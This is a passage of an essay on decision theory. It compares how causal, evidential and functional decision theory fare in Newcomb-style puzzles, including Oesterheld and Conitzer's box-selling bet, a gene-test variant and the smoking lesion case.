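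The complaint about unequal offers still applies. If the seller expects an EDT agent to buy nothing, she fills both boxes. With her errors split evenly between the boxes, each one is full 87.5 per cent of the time when the agent refuses, so an EDT agent turns down an average profit of about $1.63 on either box. A CDT agent usually faces one full box and one empty one. Schwarz makes a similar complaint about a related puzzle of Gallow's, in which EDT agents break even and CDT agents lose $60. If the predictor is right, a CDT agent first takes a box that would cost her $100 and pays $60 to swap it for an empty one, while an EDT agent's box is empty from the start. These complaints show that the two kinds of agent faced different boxes, but they don't make the CDT agent's purchase from the seller look any wiser, because she knew how the seller fills the boxes for people who buy.

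Causal theorists could also change their theory. One suggestion is that an agent should follow whichever plan CDT would have chosen on Monday. This avoids the certain loss, since refusing both offers is better than paying to cancel, but it makes no difference when there is only one offer.

A more successful change lets the buyer hold several sets of probabilities at once and judge each act by the set least favourable to it. On one set the first box is probably empty, and on another the second is, so each purchase looks bad and she buys nothing. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is worth $1,000 more on every set. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their bet a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, but they accept that this modified theory avoids it. The bet is therefore a good reason to doubt the usual way of calculating causal expected value, but a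 weaker reason to take only one box.

### Comparing EDT with FDT

Most of these comparisons are between CDT and a rival theory. They provide much less evidence about whether EDT or FDT is better, because those two theories often recommend the same act and earn the same money. The table compares their average results in four cases. The predictor is 90% accurate in the first two.

| Situation | EDT agent | FDT agent |
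|---|---|---|
| Opaque box, faithful but noisy simulator | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Both boxes transparent | $101,000 | $900,100 |
| Gene test, with both variants equally common among followers of each theory | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Seller who relies on a hidden leaning | $0 | −$0.25 |

In the gene test, the EDT agent knows only that the test has been right about 90 per cent of the public, so she takes one box. Half the followers of each theory find the million, and every FDT agent also collects the $1,000. But suppose the gene influenced which theory people adopted, so that 90 per cent of EDT agents had the one-boxing variant and 90 per cent of FDT agents had the other. EDT agents would then average $900,000 and FDT agents $101,000, although no FDT agent could have become richer by switching to EDT.

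Oesterheld and Conitzer expect FDT, like other theories that recommend one-boxing, to refuse the seller's bet. That is correct if the seller's forecast depends on how the buyer decides. In the last row's variation, the seller instead detects an unconscious leaning towards the left or right box, which the buyer can neither choose nor notice. An FDT agent treats this forecast as fixed, as a CDT agent does, so she values one of the boxes at $1.50 or more and buys it. If the two boxes seem equally good and her leaning breaks the tie, the seller can still be right 75 per cent of the time, and she loses 25 cents on average. She could avoid this loss by always choosing the left box in a tie, because her leaning would then not affect which box she bought. An EDT agent refuses to buy because she goes by the seller's record.

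Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to the intuition that the agent who one-boxes and smokes does best. Whether she does depends on how we compare agents. In Topper's version of the lesion case, three-quarters of smokers have a harmful gene, compared with a tenth of non-smokers. Of people with the gene, 80 per cent get cancer, compared with 20 per cent of people without it. If smoking adds 5 points and cancer subtracts 100, smokers average −60 and non-smokers −26. Smokers do better, by 5 points, only if we compare people who all have the gene or all lack it, or if we decide at random who smokes. A defender of FDT who relies on that comparison to justify smoking can't justify one-boxing by citing the average wealth of people who chose one box for themselves. She has to show that the predictor would have responded to a change in how those people decide.
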